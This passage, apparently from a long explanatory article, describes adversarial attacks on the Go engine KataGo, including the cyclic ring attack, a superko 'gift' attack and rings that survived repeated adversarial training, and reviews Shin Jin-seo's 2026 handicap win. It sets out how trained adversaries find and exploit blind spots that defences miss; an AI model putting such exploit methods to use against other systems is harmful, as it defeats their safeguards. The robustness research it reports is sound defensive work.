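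Self-play can reinforce an error. Suppose Black has a ring that White could capture, but the network rates it as safe. The same network chooses moves for both sides, so White doesn't attack the ring and Black doesn't defend it. The game ends with the ring still on the board, and Black wins. The training program then stores the position as a win for Black, which reinforces the network's estimate. The error can persist because White never exploits it. David Silver had expected self-play to remove errors because an engine that wrongly rates its position as winning would lose and learn from the loss.

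Random moves could expose the error, but capturing a ring usually takes several moves that the network rates as pointless. If five such moves each had a 1% chance of being played by accident, all five would occur about once in ten billion attempts.

Rings do sometimes arise naturally. KataGo's network had trained on about 57 million games, so by Wu's estimate up to 57,000 of them could have included a large, vulnerable ring. The rings would vary in shape, and judging them all correctly would change the result of fewer than one game in a thousand. Using the network's limited capacity on them would therefore have done little to improve its results in training.

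*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* also considers self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning gives an engine little reason to explore. The paper doesn't rule out a more general problem with deep learning. Wang and colleagues add that self-play tends to find and remove the easily exploited weaknesses, leaving those that an opponent would reach only by playing in a way that normally loses.

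### Does Go become more transitive with skill?

One theory had suggested that such a strong engine should be hard to beat with a weak strategy. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Wojciech Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind picture all the strategies in a game as a spinning top. Height represents strength, and width represents the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, because few strategies lose to everything, and widest among fairly weak strategies. It narrows again towards perfect play, where results depend more on skill and less on style.

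"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Each player can use moves on half the board as a code to identify their strategy, sending at least 1,000 bits of information before the game is decided. The two strategies then follow a prearranged table that determines which of them loses on purpose. The table can assign any results, including ones that form the cycle. Nobody would play like this to win, so the proof doesn't show whether such cycles exist among strong players.

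*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) examined recorded games from the website Lichess and found the most cycles among players with middling ratings and fewer among the strongest and weakest. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern in more than 10,000 recorded games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

The cyclic attack does not fit this picture, because the cycle of novice, adversary and KataGo runs from near the bottom of the skill range to far above the best humans.

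The conflict is even clearer in a stricter version of the theory, which sorts strategies into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. The novice, the adversary and KataGo must therefore share a layer. Everyone who beats the novice but loses to KataGo must also be in that layer, and that includes most of the world's Go players. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that any finite game can be sorted this way by putting all its strategies in one layer, but that the result is then useless.

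The attack doesn't contradict the chess and xiangqi data, which come from people playing ordinary opponents, not from programs trained to beat one particular player. Czarnecki and colleagues also warned that training can produce weak strategies that beat a chosen opponent, and mentioned exploits that human players had found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2. Beating every human doesn't show that an engine is near the narrow tip, which represents perfect play, and nobody knows how far KataGo is from it.

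Czarnecki and colleagues recommend training against a varied population of strategies. They prove that one such method keeps improving, provided the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it reaches. If KataGo shares a layer with beginners, nobody could build a population that large.

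## Attempts to repair the weakness, from 2022 to now

Self-play rarely produces a large ring that the opponent can capture, so the obvious repair was to add such rings to the training games. In December 2022, hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy became the starting points for 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. This should keep KataGo from misjudging endangered rings when it plays both sides. If a game begins shortly before a possible capture, the search can find the capture, and the training program then records the position as a loss for the ring's owner. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, the project added more positions as Go players found other rings that KataGo misjudged, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

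The repair worked against the attack it was designed for. FAR AI's *Early adversarial training* reports that a KataGo network from May 2023, after five months of this training, played without search and won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original adversary. That adversary had won every game against the 2022 network under the same conditions.

Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network. It won 188 of 400 games (47%) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. The second sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 33%. The adversary still captured rings, but it built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner. KataGo had apparently learned to handle rings like the ones it had trained on, but not rings in general.

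### Three kinds of robustness

Tom Tseng and four colleagues, including Kellin Pelrine and Tony Wang, then tested whether KataGo's later networks or more thorough defences would resist attacks better. They expected Go to be a favourable case for defence because engines are already far stronger than people, an opponent can only make legal moves, and beginners can learn to defend against the cyclic attack in minutes. Defending an image recognition system against attacks can reduce its accuracy on ordinary images, but Go has no such trade-off in principle, because a perfect player is also impossible to exploit.

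Tseng and colleagues define three ways in which an engine can be robust:

- **Human robustness.** There is no point in a game at which an all-knowing observer could hand the engine's decisions to a person of ordinary skill who would then consistently, and on purpose, get a substantially better result.
- **Training-compute robustness.** It takes a large amount of computation to train an adversary that beats the engine.
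- **Inference-compute robustness.** The engine can overcome its weaknesses efficiently by searching more during the game.

In the definition of human robustness, the observer chooses the moment when a person takes over, because no ordinary player could beat the engine over a whole game. That person does not know what will happen next. The words "on purpose" exclude lucky defences. For example, some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already dead, and may happen to remove stones that an adversary needed. They would lose this protection as they improved and stopped wasting those moves.

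Tseng and colleagues gave each adversary the same access and the same 600 visits per move as the original. None of the adversaries could inspect the engine's internal weights.

### The gift attack

The researchers first tested KataGo's own training on ring positions as a defence. They attacked its strongest network from December 2023, which had received a year of this training. To encourage a new kind of attack, they started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to build rings.

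The new adversary won 91% of its games against KataGo with 512 visits, well above the estimated 64 at which this network becomes superhuman. It got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing, without using a ring.

The attack depends on positional superko, a broader version of the ko rule that forbids any move recreating an earlier position of the whole board. It works like this:

1. KataGo has a single stone inside the area of a dead enemy group. It adds a second stone next to it, although this gains nothing.
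2. The adversary captures both stones by playing one of its own.
3. KataGo needs to capture that stone in return. But this would leave KataGo with one stone where it had one before step 1, and the board would look exactly as it did then, so the rule forbids the move.

KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses the extra turn to make a second eye. Its dead group is now alive.

FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* describes one such game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first gave away two stones at move 206, which did no harm. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, so another gift there would save the adversary's group. KataGo made that gift at move 344 and still appeared to be ahead, but it made another on the left side at move 366 and lost the game.

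KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. Even without those rules, the gift would gain KataGo nothing. The attack therefore shows that KataGo had at least one serious weakness unrelated to rings, although more search largely prevents it.

Pelrine also learned this attack, but beat KataGo with it only when KataGo used a single visit per move. At 256 and 512 visits he could set up the right positions, but KataGo did not offer the stones. The researchers suspect that other moves on the board must have just the right value, so that KataGo rates none of them much higher than the gift but also does not search the area closely enough to find the consequences. A person can hardly see this balance, though a program can learn it over many thousands of games.

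### More rings

The December 2023 network also remained vulnerable to rings. After further retraining, the cyclic adversary won 65% of its games against it at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. After more than 20 failed attempts to copy this attack, Pelrine won with it at 512 visits.

In his failed attempts, KataGo had responded to the danger in time. In the game he won, he used another threat to hide the danger. At move 277 he threatened to cut off a tail of stones attached to the ring, and the same move filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him capture the tail. It could still have saved the ring and kept a considerable lead by capturing part of the group inside, but it played elsewhere. The researchers think the last threat has to look like a natural move with another purpose, which would also be a good way to deceive a human.

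In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then attacked KataGo's May 2024 network with another retrained adversary, which built larger, oblong rings. It won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. At high search, it did better than the previous adversary had against the older network, despite KataGo's additional training.

The new attack also required little additional compute. Training the adversary took 3,671 GPU-days in total, but 3,378 of those had gone into the version that attacked the May 2023 network, and adapting that version took only 293. KataGo's own training used about 8,000 GPU-days between the December and May networks, though nearly all of that went into ordinary self-play.

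Pelrine found the larger ring easier to build. He beat KataGo with 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He chose the December 2023 network to compare the difficulty with that of his earlier games, so this win does not show that a human can beat the May 2024 network.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The KataGo project had added new positions to its training data only after someone found a new attack. Tseng and colleagues made this process systematic, starting with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, they trained the engine against the latest adversary until the engine's results stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the improved engine. They repeated this nine times.

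Their procedure gave the attacks much more weight than KataGo's training did. The engine played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It played the games against the adversary from the start instead of from chosen positions, which requires more games but doesn't require anyone to understand the attack well enough to write down examples.

With 256 visits, the engine soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, and it kept its defences against the earlier ones. But it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries play very weak Go, and it remained vulnerable when limited to a few visits.

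After the ninth defence, the researchers trained the adversary once more. It won 59% of its games against the final engine at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. According to FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training*, the adversary's distinctive method was to place four stones in a small diamond near the centre and let the engine build a ring around them. To people, this attack looks almost the same as the earlier ones and is just as easy to defend against. The engine still misjudged this ring after training against a series of others.

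Each adversary in the series had developed from the one before, so the engine might have learned to resist only one family of attacks. To check this, the researchers trained two more adversaries that had never faced the engine's intermediate versions.

One attacker started from the early adversary that did not yet build rings. It won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It lures the engine into forming bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. The connection is normally very strong, because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can play on the other. But both points are also liberties of the ring, and defending the joint fills them. In one game the engine connected two joints, at moves 218 and 220, then made a fatal mistake at move 222 and lost the ring on the next move.

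The other adversary started from the original cyclic adversary and won 91.5% of its games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. It passes several times at the beginning of the game, and the researchers could not establish why. When KataGo has White, it could pass too and win by komi, but one of its default settings prevents this. Changing the setting defeats the adversary, but the researchers believe they would have found a different attack if they had trained with the setting changed.

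More search therefore protects this engine from two of the three attacks. The win rates could have fallen sharply because the defence works at high search, or because those two adversaries had stopped improving for reasons unrelated to the defence. The same thing had happened earlier in the experiment, when the fifth, sixth and eighth adversaries did poorly against the engines they trained on. Those engines looked robust until the ninth adversary beat them all.

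The defence also reduced the engine's ordinary strength. With both sides using 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network won 66% of its games against the defended one, a lead of about 115 Elo points. This training procedure sacrificed some strength for robustness, though perfect play may involve no conflict between the two.

### A transformer instead of a convolutional network

Wu had blamed the misjudged rings partly on KataGo's convolutional network. In a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, a single layer can pass information between any two points on the board, not just between neighbours. If convolution caused the weakness, an engine built on a transformer should not have it.

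Tseng and colleagues built a Go engine with a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. The engine learned entirely by playing against itself, so it could not have copied the error from a convolutional engine's games. Its training took 563 GPU-days, compared with nearly 22,000 for the 2022 KataGo network.

This engine played three games against the professionals Yilun Yang and Ryan Li and lost one, to Li, after a mistake in a corner sequence called the flying dagger. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game, which the engine won by four points. FAR AI's *Vision transformer* puts its rating at 3,877 with 32,768 visits, about the same as the best human players. It is much weaker than KataGo at the same level of search, so testing it at a superhuman level requires many visits.

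The original cyclic adversary, without further training, won 2.5% of its games against the new engine at 512 visits, similar to its results against Leela Zero and ELF. After retraining, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the engine at 65,536 visits with a ring. The engine misjudges ring positions even on an 11 by 11 board, where the original adversary could not build rings against KataGo.

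These results show that the weakness can occur without convolution, though the type of network may still matter. The transformer had little training and only 16 layers, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that a much deeper one might do better.

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju and colleagues report better results from a mixed design. They compared a network of seven convolutional and three transformer blocks with one of ten convolutional blocks, training both on a million human games. From 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had beaten KataGo, they took positions where the ring was already on the board and had each network play the adversary 30 times from every position. The adversary won 70% of its games against the convolutional network and 24% against the mixed one.

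This is a real improvement, but the mixed network still has trouble recognising rings. The researchers had both networks predict who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 to +1. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. Predicting 0 for every stone, which represents complete uncertainty, would give an error of 1.

Ju and colleagues tested the mixed network only against the existing adversary. KataGo's training on ring positions had stopped that adversary almost completely, but a retrained version of the adversary then won nearly half its games. Nobody knows how the mixed network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

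### How much the defences achieved

The table below gives the results of all these attacks, mostly as Tseng and colleagues report them. The training computation listed for each adversary includes that of the earlier versions it was built from. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's training took more computation than Wang and colleagues had assumed, so the table lists the original adversary's computation as 10% of KataGo's instead of 14%.

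| Engine | Adversary | Adversary's training in GPU-days (share of engine's) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | original | 2,223 (10%) | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | retrained | 3,378 (13%) | 47% at 4,096, 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 1,865 (6%) | 91% at 512 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | retrained again | 4,476 (13%) | 65% at 4,096, 27% at 65,536 |
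| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 3,671 (9%) | 75% at 4,096, 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | last of the series | 7,337 (26%) | 59% at 4,096, 42% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | bamboo joints | 1,401 (5%) | 81% at 512, 4% at 4,096 |
| After nine rounds | early passes | 2,434 (9%) | 91.5% at 512, 5% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | retrained | 2,632 (467%) | 78% at 65,536 |

None of the engines is human-robust, because in each case an amateur who took over at the right moment could have saved the game. Pelrine himself beat both the December 2023 KataGo and the vision transformer.

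Training-compute robustness is harder to judge. The attacks that still work against a lot of search took more computation to train than the original attack, and the one against the nine-round engine took more than three times as much. But KataGo's own training also grew, so the attack on the May 2024 network took a slightly smaller share of KataGo's training compute than the original had. The vision transformer seems to do best by this measure, because training the adversary took more than four times as much computation as training the transformer. But most of that computation went into the original attack on KataGo. Adapting the attack to the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, less than the transformer's own training.

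The best evidence that the defences worked comes from games in which KataGo was given more search. The original adversary still won 72% of its games against the 2022 KataGo at ten million visits. None of the later adversaries did as well against a defended KataGo network, even when it had only 65,536. The nine-round engine at 4,096 visits is also fairly safe from two of the three adversaries trained against it. Wu claimed only partial success. He titled the 2023 Reddit post announcing the results "KataGo should be partially resistant to cyclic groups now".

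The defences made KataGo harder to beat with a ring, but an opponent trained against the May 2024 network still had more than a 50% chance of beating it, even at 65,536 visits.

### Repairs that remain untested

Training an engine to resist any particular attack takes little computation. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 18 times as much computation as the defences. The attacker still has the advantage, because the engine has to handle every possible ring, while the attacker needs only one that works and can start searching for it after the engine's training has ended.

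Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest finding attacks with less computation, so that an engine could train against many more of them. One method, latent adversarial training, skips the search for actual games and instead alters the numbers inside the network to cause errors directly. The other option is to make engines learn more from each attack. A person who has understood one ring can usually recognise the next, but KataGo still could not do this after 17 months of training.

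Other training methods might avoid the problem from the start. In policy-space response oracles, the training program maintains a population of strategies and repeatedly adds a new one trained to beat a mixture of the others, so it might find the cyclic attack by itself. DeepMind trained DeepNash, its program for the board game Stratego, to aim directly for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. DeepNash succeeded at Stratego, which has hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go, but that does not show that the same method would produce a Go engine as strong as KataGo.

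An engine could also keep learning while it is in use. An adversary would then have to find new weaknesses faster than the engine removed them.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since the last of these tests. Its training site lists a larger type of network from May 2024, then two strong networks from outside contributors in March and April 2026. The April network has 40 blocks and 768 channels, three times as many channels as the network that Wang and colleagues attacked. The project began using it to generate self-play games, and by then the training run had collected about 95 million games.

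In the summer of 2026, KataGo also adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, by AI Sensei, announces that the site's reviews now use KataGo's strongest transformer network. AI Sensei, which sells these reviews, describes the network as significantly stronger at about the same speed, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The announcement does not mention ring-shaped groups.

None of the updates on KataGo's site mentions them either, but the site also didn't announce the original repair in December 2022, so the omission means little. Its published ratings don't help, because they come from games between KataGo networks. The project uses a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but it would never include an adversary that loses to beginners.

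No one appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack against a 2026 KataGo network. There is reason to expect some improvement, since the new networks are larger and stronger, and the results of Ju and colleagues suggest that transformer layers can help a network recognise rings. But the May 2024 network was also stronger than its predecessors and had trained on more ring positions, and the adversary still won most of its games against it. A new test would require retraining an adversary against the current network. That took 293 GPU-days in 2024 and would probably take more now, because each training game requires more computation with a larger network.

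## Shin Jin-seo's handicap match against KataGo, July 2026

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo received a two-stone handicap against KataGo in Seoul and won 2–1. The match tested KataGo's ordinary play, whereas Wang, Tseng and their colleagues had looked for its worst case. Shin, then 26, was the world's top-ranked player and had led the South Korean ranking for more than six years. The organisers staged the match to mark the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol.

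Shin chose the size of the handicap. Three days before the first game, he said that people cannot beat an engine in an even game and that three stones would make him the favourite, the journalist Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

### The terms

Shin had five hours for each game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. In game 2 Shin's clock ran for about four hours and KataGo's for at most 50 minutes, so this rule prevented a lot of search, though KataGo would have spent much of it on moves that Shin did not play.

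The Go site Tygem ran KataGo on four linked RTX 3090 graphics cards. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that KataGo can weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. If each variation is one visit in KataGo's search, that is about 50 times the 512 visits with which Wang and colleagues estimated an older KataGo to be some 650 Elo points above the best human. A week after the match, Shin said in a Seoul Shinmun interview, *AI·인간의 미래, ‘공존’에 달렸다… 맞설 수 없다면 ‘동행’이 답이다* (2026), that 20 seconds was enough for KataGo to play its best move every time. So the time limit probably did not make KataGo weak.

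Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다* and Asia Today's *신진서, 현존 최강 AI ‘카타고’에 승리…“절단 수가 승착* describe the hardware but do not name the network or the handicap settings. Both matter because KataGo's networks differ in strength, and an operator can set the program to play as if it searches more than its opponent, which makes it more aggressive when it gives a handicap.

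Most reports put Shin's starting lead at about 18 points, which suggests that White gave up the komi. In South Korea komi is normally 6.5 points, roughly the value of half a move, so a free move is worth about 13. Two handicap stones are therefore worth about 19 points if White gives up the komi and 13 if White keeps it. White presumably kept half a point to rule out ties, since Shin won by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

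### What a 99% chance of winning means

The broadcast showed Shin with a 99% chance of winning at the start of each game. He had put his own chances at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」…囲碁世界1位の申真諝九段、1敗の後に2連勝で逆転* (2026).

The two numbers apply to different players. An engine's value network learns mainly from games the engine plays against itself, so 99% is roughly how often KataGo would win if it played Shin's side against itself.

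A simple model with invented numbers shows how much Black's chances with the same starting lead depend on who is playing. Suppose that when KataGo plays a copy of itself, neither side gains on average, and the change in the lead over a game has a standard deviation of 8 points. A starting lead of 18.5 points is then 2.3 standard deviations, so Black wins 99% of the games. Now suppose Shin plays Black and loses an average of 18 points to KataGo over the game, with a standard deviation of 12. He finishes half a point ahead on average and wins about 52% of the games. If he loses 34 points on average, he wins only 10%.

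The estimate has the same limitation later in the game. A 99% chance of winning after 150 moves means that KataGo would almost never lose from that position, but a human still has to find the remaining moves.

### Game 1: an odd second move

Shin planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. KataGo disrupted the plan with its second move, which approached his corner stone from three spaces away. People would normally play closer to the stone or extend along the side. Shin thought the move lost KataGo about a point, but he had not prepared for it and said it made a month's work useless.

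Shin's lead began to collapse around move 70. At move 103 he tried to split White's groups in the centre and on the lower side, and the estimate favoured White for the first time. KataGo then placed a stone on the second line inside his lower right corner and captured five of his stones. Shin started a ko fight at the top, fell further behind and resigned after move 245, when he was 28.8 points down and had almost two hours left on his clock.

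Shin told Seoul Shinmun that he lost his composure because he believed nobody can come back against an engine once it is ahead. He had started with a large lead, so he may have lost partly because he abandoned a defensive plan too early.

### Game 2: a memorised opening and a cut

On 19 July Shin settled as much of the board as he could before the game became difficult. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, KataGo invaded Shin's lower right corner, and Shin steered the game into a long standard sequence, choosing a complicated variation over a simpler one. After 53 moves and about five minutes, the two sides had settled a quarter of the board.

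Yangcheng Evening News identifies the sequence as the flying dagger. KataGo had trained on many of its variations and was unlikely to make a mistake in them, but Shin had memorised the moves too and played them without error. They made up about 18% of his moves in the game.

The fight came later, in the centre. Shin could have connected his stones and waited, but he cut White's large group in two. Afterwards he called the cut the winning move and said he would not have risked it if he had been short of time.

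Korea JoongAng Daily places the cut at move 102, but Kyunghyang Shinmun and Asia Today place it at move 160. Move 160 fits better with what Shin told Seoul Shinmun, that he was seven or eight points ahead and the middle game was turning into the late game. The players may also have made two separate cuts.

At move 160, according to Asia Today, Shin's lead grew from six points to eight while his estimated chance of winning fell from 99% to 98%. This can happen because a fight makes the final margin less certain. In the model above, a six-point lead with a standard deviation of 2.5 points gives a 99% chance of winning, and an eight-point lead with a standard deviation of 4 points gives 98%. Shin did not know exactly how far ahead he was, and said he would have played more safely if he had.

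KataGo counterattacked, and Shin's estimated chance of winning dropped to 89% before he recovered and won by 4.5 points. The game lasted 290 moves, according to Korea JoongAng Daily, Kyunghyang Shinmun and Asia Today. Yangcheng Evening News gives 299, which is probably a mistake.

### Game 3: a quiet win

KataGo switched from the star point to a 3-4 point for its opening move in the last game. Each corner has two 3-4 points, and Shin thought for 2 minutes and 25 seconds before taking the less familiar one in the lower right. He explained in Kyunghyang Shinmun's *2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨* that in practice the usual reply had always led to similar games with good results, but he wanted to try a new path.

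From there he kept to his original plan of taking territory and avoiding large fights. By about move 80 he had built a huge framework from the top of the board to the centre. In the upper right he knowingly accepted a small loss to keep the position simple. Park Jung-sang, a 9 dan professional who commentated on the game, singled out that choice in Segye Ilbo's *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*.

Shin won by 11.5 points after 221 moves. The Korea Times reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95%, while Kyunghyang Shinmun puts the minimum at 99%. He received 250 million won (about $168,000) for the three games, as well as a car.

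Shin won both games through ordinary play, finishing with more points than KataGo. Accounts of the games describe no ring-shaped group or anything else like the attack Pelrine had used against KataGo.

### Does KataGo refuse to gamble?

After the match, Shin said KataGo's weakness was being "too perfect", because it "doesn't take desperate risks" when it is behind. When human players are losing, they often try a move that makes their position worse if the opponent answers correctly but wins the game if the opponent does not.

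KataGo's search has a reason to avoid such moves. It expects replies like its own, so it gives little weight to mistakes that only a human would make. Suppose KataGo is well behind and can choose between a quiet move and a gamble. Shin would miss the correct answer to the gamble 30% of the time, but the search puts that chance at 0.5%. With invented winning chances, the choice looks like this:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chances | Its real chances against Shin |
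|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 1% | 10% |
| Gamble, if Shin answers correctly | 0.1% | 5% |
| Gamble, if Shin does not | 80% | 80% |
| Gamble, on average | 0.5% | 27.5% |

KataGo plays the quiet move, although the gamble would nearly triple its chance of beating Shin. The program that Wang and colleagues trained to attack KataGo would have chosen the gamble, because it predicted the mistakes its opponent would actually make.

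If White is lost from the start, every move loses against perfect play, so a perfect player would need some other reason to choose one move over another. KataGo's problem was therefore its lack of a good model of Shin, rather than perfection.

KataGo's search gives some weight to the score as well as the chance of winning, as Wu explained in his 2019 paper on the engine. When every move has a poor chance of winning, KataGo can still choose the one that loses by less, which gave it another reason to keep playing well. AlphaGo maximised only its chance of winning, and its play got much worse when that chance became small in game 4 against Lee. Shin had noticed this difference before the match. In Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*, he contrasted AlphaGo, which was content to win by half a point, with KataGo, which keeps widening the gap.

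This is a reasonable way to play a handicap game. The stronger side doesn't need tricks if the weaker side loses a fraction of a point on most moves. In game 2, KataGo had cut Shin's lead from about 18 points to six by move 160.

Shin's remark describes game 3 best. In game 2, KataGo answered his cut with an attack that made him think he might lose. Its second move in game 1 also looks like a small gamble, since by his estimate it gave up a point and took him out of his preparation. The more aggressive handicap setting could produce a move like that, but so could a network that rated the move differently from the network Shin had studied.

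Riskier play might well have helped KataGo. Shin said that when he fought back directly against its attacks in practice, he sometimes lost his lead very early. He also tried to exploit its predictability, since it always plays the move it rates highest. He admitted that this hardly worked in game 2, and in game 3 he departed from the opening he could predict best.

### How many stones stronger?

Many experts had said that a single win for Shin would be a success, and some analysts thought people might need a handicap of as many as six stones. Asia Today reports that professionals had lost to KataGo with three stones, and at least one had lost with four.

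Shin's practice games suggested a smaller gap, at least for him. On 14 July he said that before the organisers invited him, he had never lost to KataGo with three stones and never won with two, but that he started to win with two once he began to prepare seriously. After the match he contradicted this, telling Seoul Shinmun that he had never won with two stones while preparing, even against a weaker KataGo with less time per move. Neither account suggests that he needed anything close to six stones.

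Three games are too few to establish how often Shin would win, since a 2–1 result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from 9% to 99%. If Shin's 10% estimate referred to each game, it implied less than a 3% chance of winning at least two of the three, so he was probably too pessimistic. After the match, he said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

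The margins roughly show the gap in points between Shin and KataGo. Shin started each game 18.5 points ahead. He won game 2 by 4.5 points and game 3 by 11.5, so he lost 14 points of his lead in the first of these and seven in the second. In game 1 he had lost about 47 points when he resigned, though a losing player takes risks that widen the margin. Without the handicap, the same moves would have lost even his best game, but both sides would have played an even game differently. Shin gave up points on purpose to protect his lead, and he said that in an even game he would have to fight and create complications.

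Shin's win with two stones puzzled people who had assumed that engines were much further ahead. Chosun Online reports an estimate that the 2016 version of AlphaGo would need three stones to play KataGo on equal terms. That version beat Lee 4–1 without a handicap, so a human should apparently need more than three stones against KataGo.

One reason is that, as David Silver had warned, handicaps between engines do not carry over to games against people.

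Elo ratings also make the gap look larger than it is on the board. Suppose one player is two points better per game than another. If the final margin has a standard deviation of 12 points, as it might between humans, the better player wins 57% of the games and leads by about 46 Elo points. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, as it might be between two very accurate engines, the same advantage wins 84% of the games and is worth about 290 Elo points. Engines can therefore gain hundreds of Elo points on each other while gaining only a few points on the board. The number of handicap stones an engine can give is also limited, because no engine can do better than perfect play, and professionals used to say that the best of them would need three stones against God.

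Shin has suggested measuring the gap more finely with a rematch in which he takes two stones but gives KataGo two or three points. He says in NOWnews' *人類的逆襲！圍棋世界第一申真諝2：1逆轉擊敗最強AI「KataGo」* that this would be extremely hard but not impossible. He would still have won game 2 by 1.5 points if three points had been deducted from his score.

### Have humans caught up?

In *신진서의 승전보 다시 읽기*, the columnist Kim acknowledges that some people called the result a "planned victory" because the terms favoured Shin, but thinks humans have clearly narrowed the gap. The criticism seems too harsh, since even Shin expected to lose at that handicap. But Kim's conclusion is hard to check, because nobody had measured the gap in stones in 2016, and KataGo has also improved.

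Park also believes people have improved. He told The Korea Times that without ten years of learning from engines, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. Shin credits studying KataGo for his rise to world number one, according to NOWnews' *圍棋「最強AI」為何輸了？*. He uses engines to find his recurring mistakes and to analyse opponents, who use them to analyse him. He says most top players have memorised the engines' preferred opening moves, so the advantage goes to those who understand the moves well enough to adapt them.

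Game records show that professional play has changed. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely the fights on a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point, then added a stone at random and recorded how the predictions changed. They assigned a strong link to groups and contested areas whose predictions changed together, especially if they were close to each other. They combined the links into a single number called tension, which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board.

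Professionals after 2016 played positions with more tension than those of 2000–2015, nearly as much as Leela Zero with 200 visits. AlphaGo cannot be the only cause, because the rise began around 2008, when programs using Monte Carlo tree search were still weak. Tension also doesn't measure skill, since random moves produce the most tension for most of the game and beginners produce more than masters. The study shows that professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, as engines do, but not that they play better. Cerioli and colleagues cite earlier research that gives more direct evidence of improvement, linking exposure to engines with better moves.

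The extra complexity remains difficult for people. In balanced positions, human error rates rose steadily through the late middle game, while engine error rates stayed low. Before the match, Shin had said the middle game would be decisive, because from there on a player can no longer rely on memory. In the match, he went against the modern trend by settling as much of the board as he could before the middle game.

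## What a human win shows about a Go engine

Lee Sedol, Kellin Pelrine and Shin Jin-seo all beat engines that people had called superhuman. Wins like these suggest a simple argument:

1. Humans have beaten the engine.
2. Humans cannot beat a superhuman player.
3. So the engine is not superhuman.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, and humans have beaten these engines. The weak premise is that humans cannot beat a superhuman player. "Superhuman" normally means stronger than the best humans in ordinary play, and a stronger player still loses sometimes. Wang and colleagues call an engine strongly superhuman if it wins at least 90% of its games against the best human. An engine that wins exactly 90% of its games loses at least one game in 41% of five-game matches, and one that wins 99% does so in about 5% of them.

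A single loss to a human shows that a Go engine is not superhuman if "superhuman" means that no human can ever win. But no number of victories could prove that an engine is superhuman in this sense. By the same standard, a world champion would not be stronger than a rival who had once beaten him. A more useful standard is whether any human can reliably beat the engine after studying it.

The three players' results bear on these standards differently:

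| | Lee, 2016 | Shin, 2026 | Pelrine, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | AlphaGo | KataGo | JBXKata005, a version of KataGo |
| Terms | even | two-stone handicap | even |
| How the human won | ordinary play | ordinary play | cyclic attack |
| Human's wins | 1 of 5 | 2 of 3 | 14 of 15 |
| 95% interval for the human's chance of winning a game | 0.5% to 72% | 9% to 99% | 68% to 99.8% |
| Chance of at least this many wins if each game were a coin toss | 97% | 50% | 0.05% |

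Lee's interval runs from 0.5% to 72%, and the others can be read the same way. If his chance of winning each game had been only 0.5%, he would have had a 2.5% chance of winning at least one of the five. If it had been 72%, he would have had a 2.5% chance of winning one or none. His actual result would be very surprising if his chance of winning each game were outside this range. The calculation assumes that the chance stayed the same from game to game, which is doubtful for players who changed their approach after each loss.

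### Lee's win on even terms

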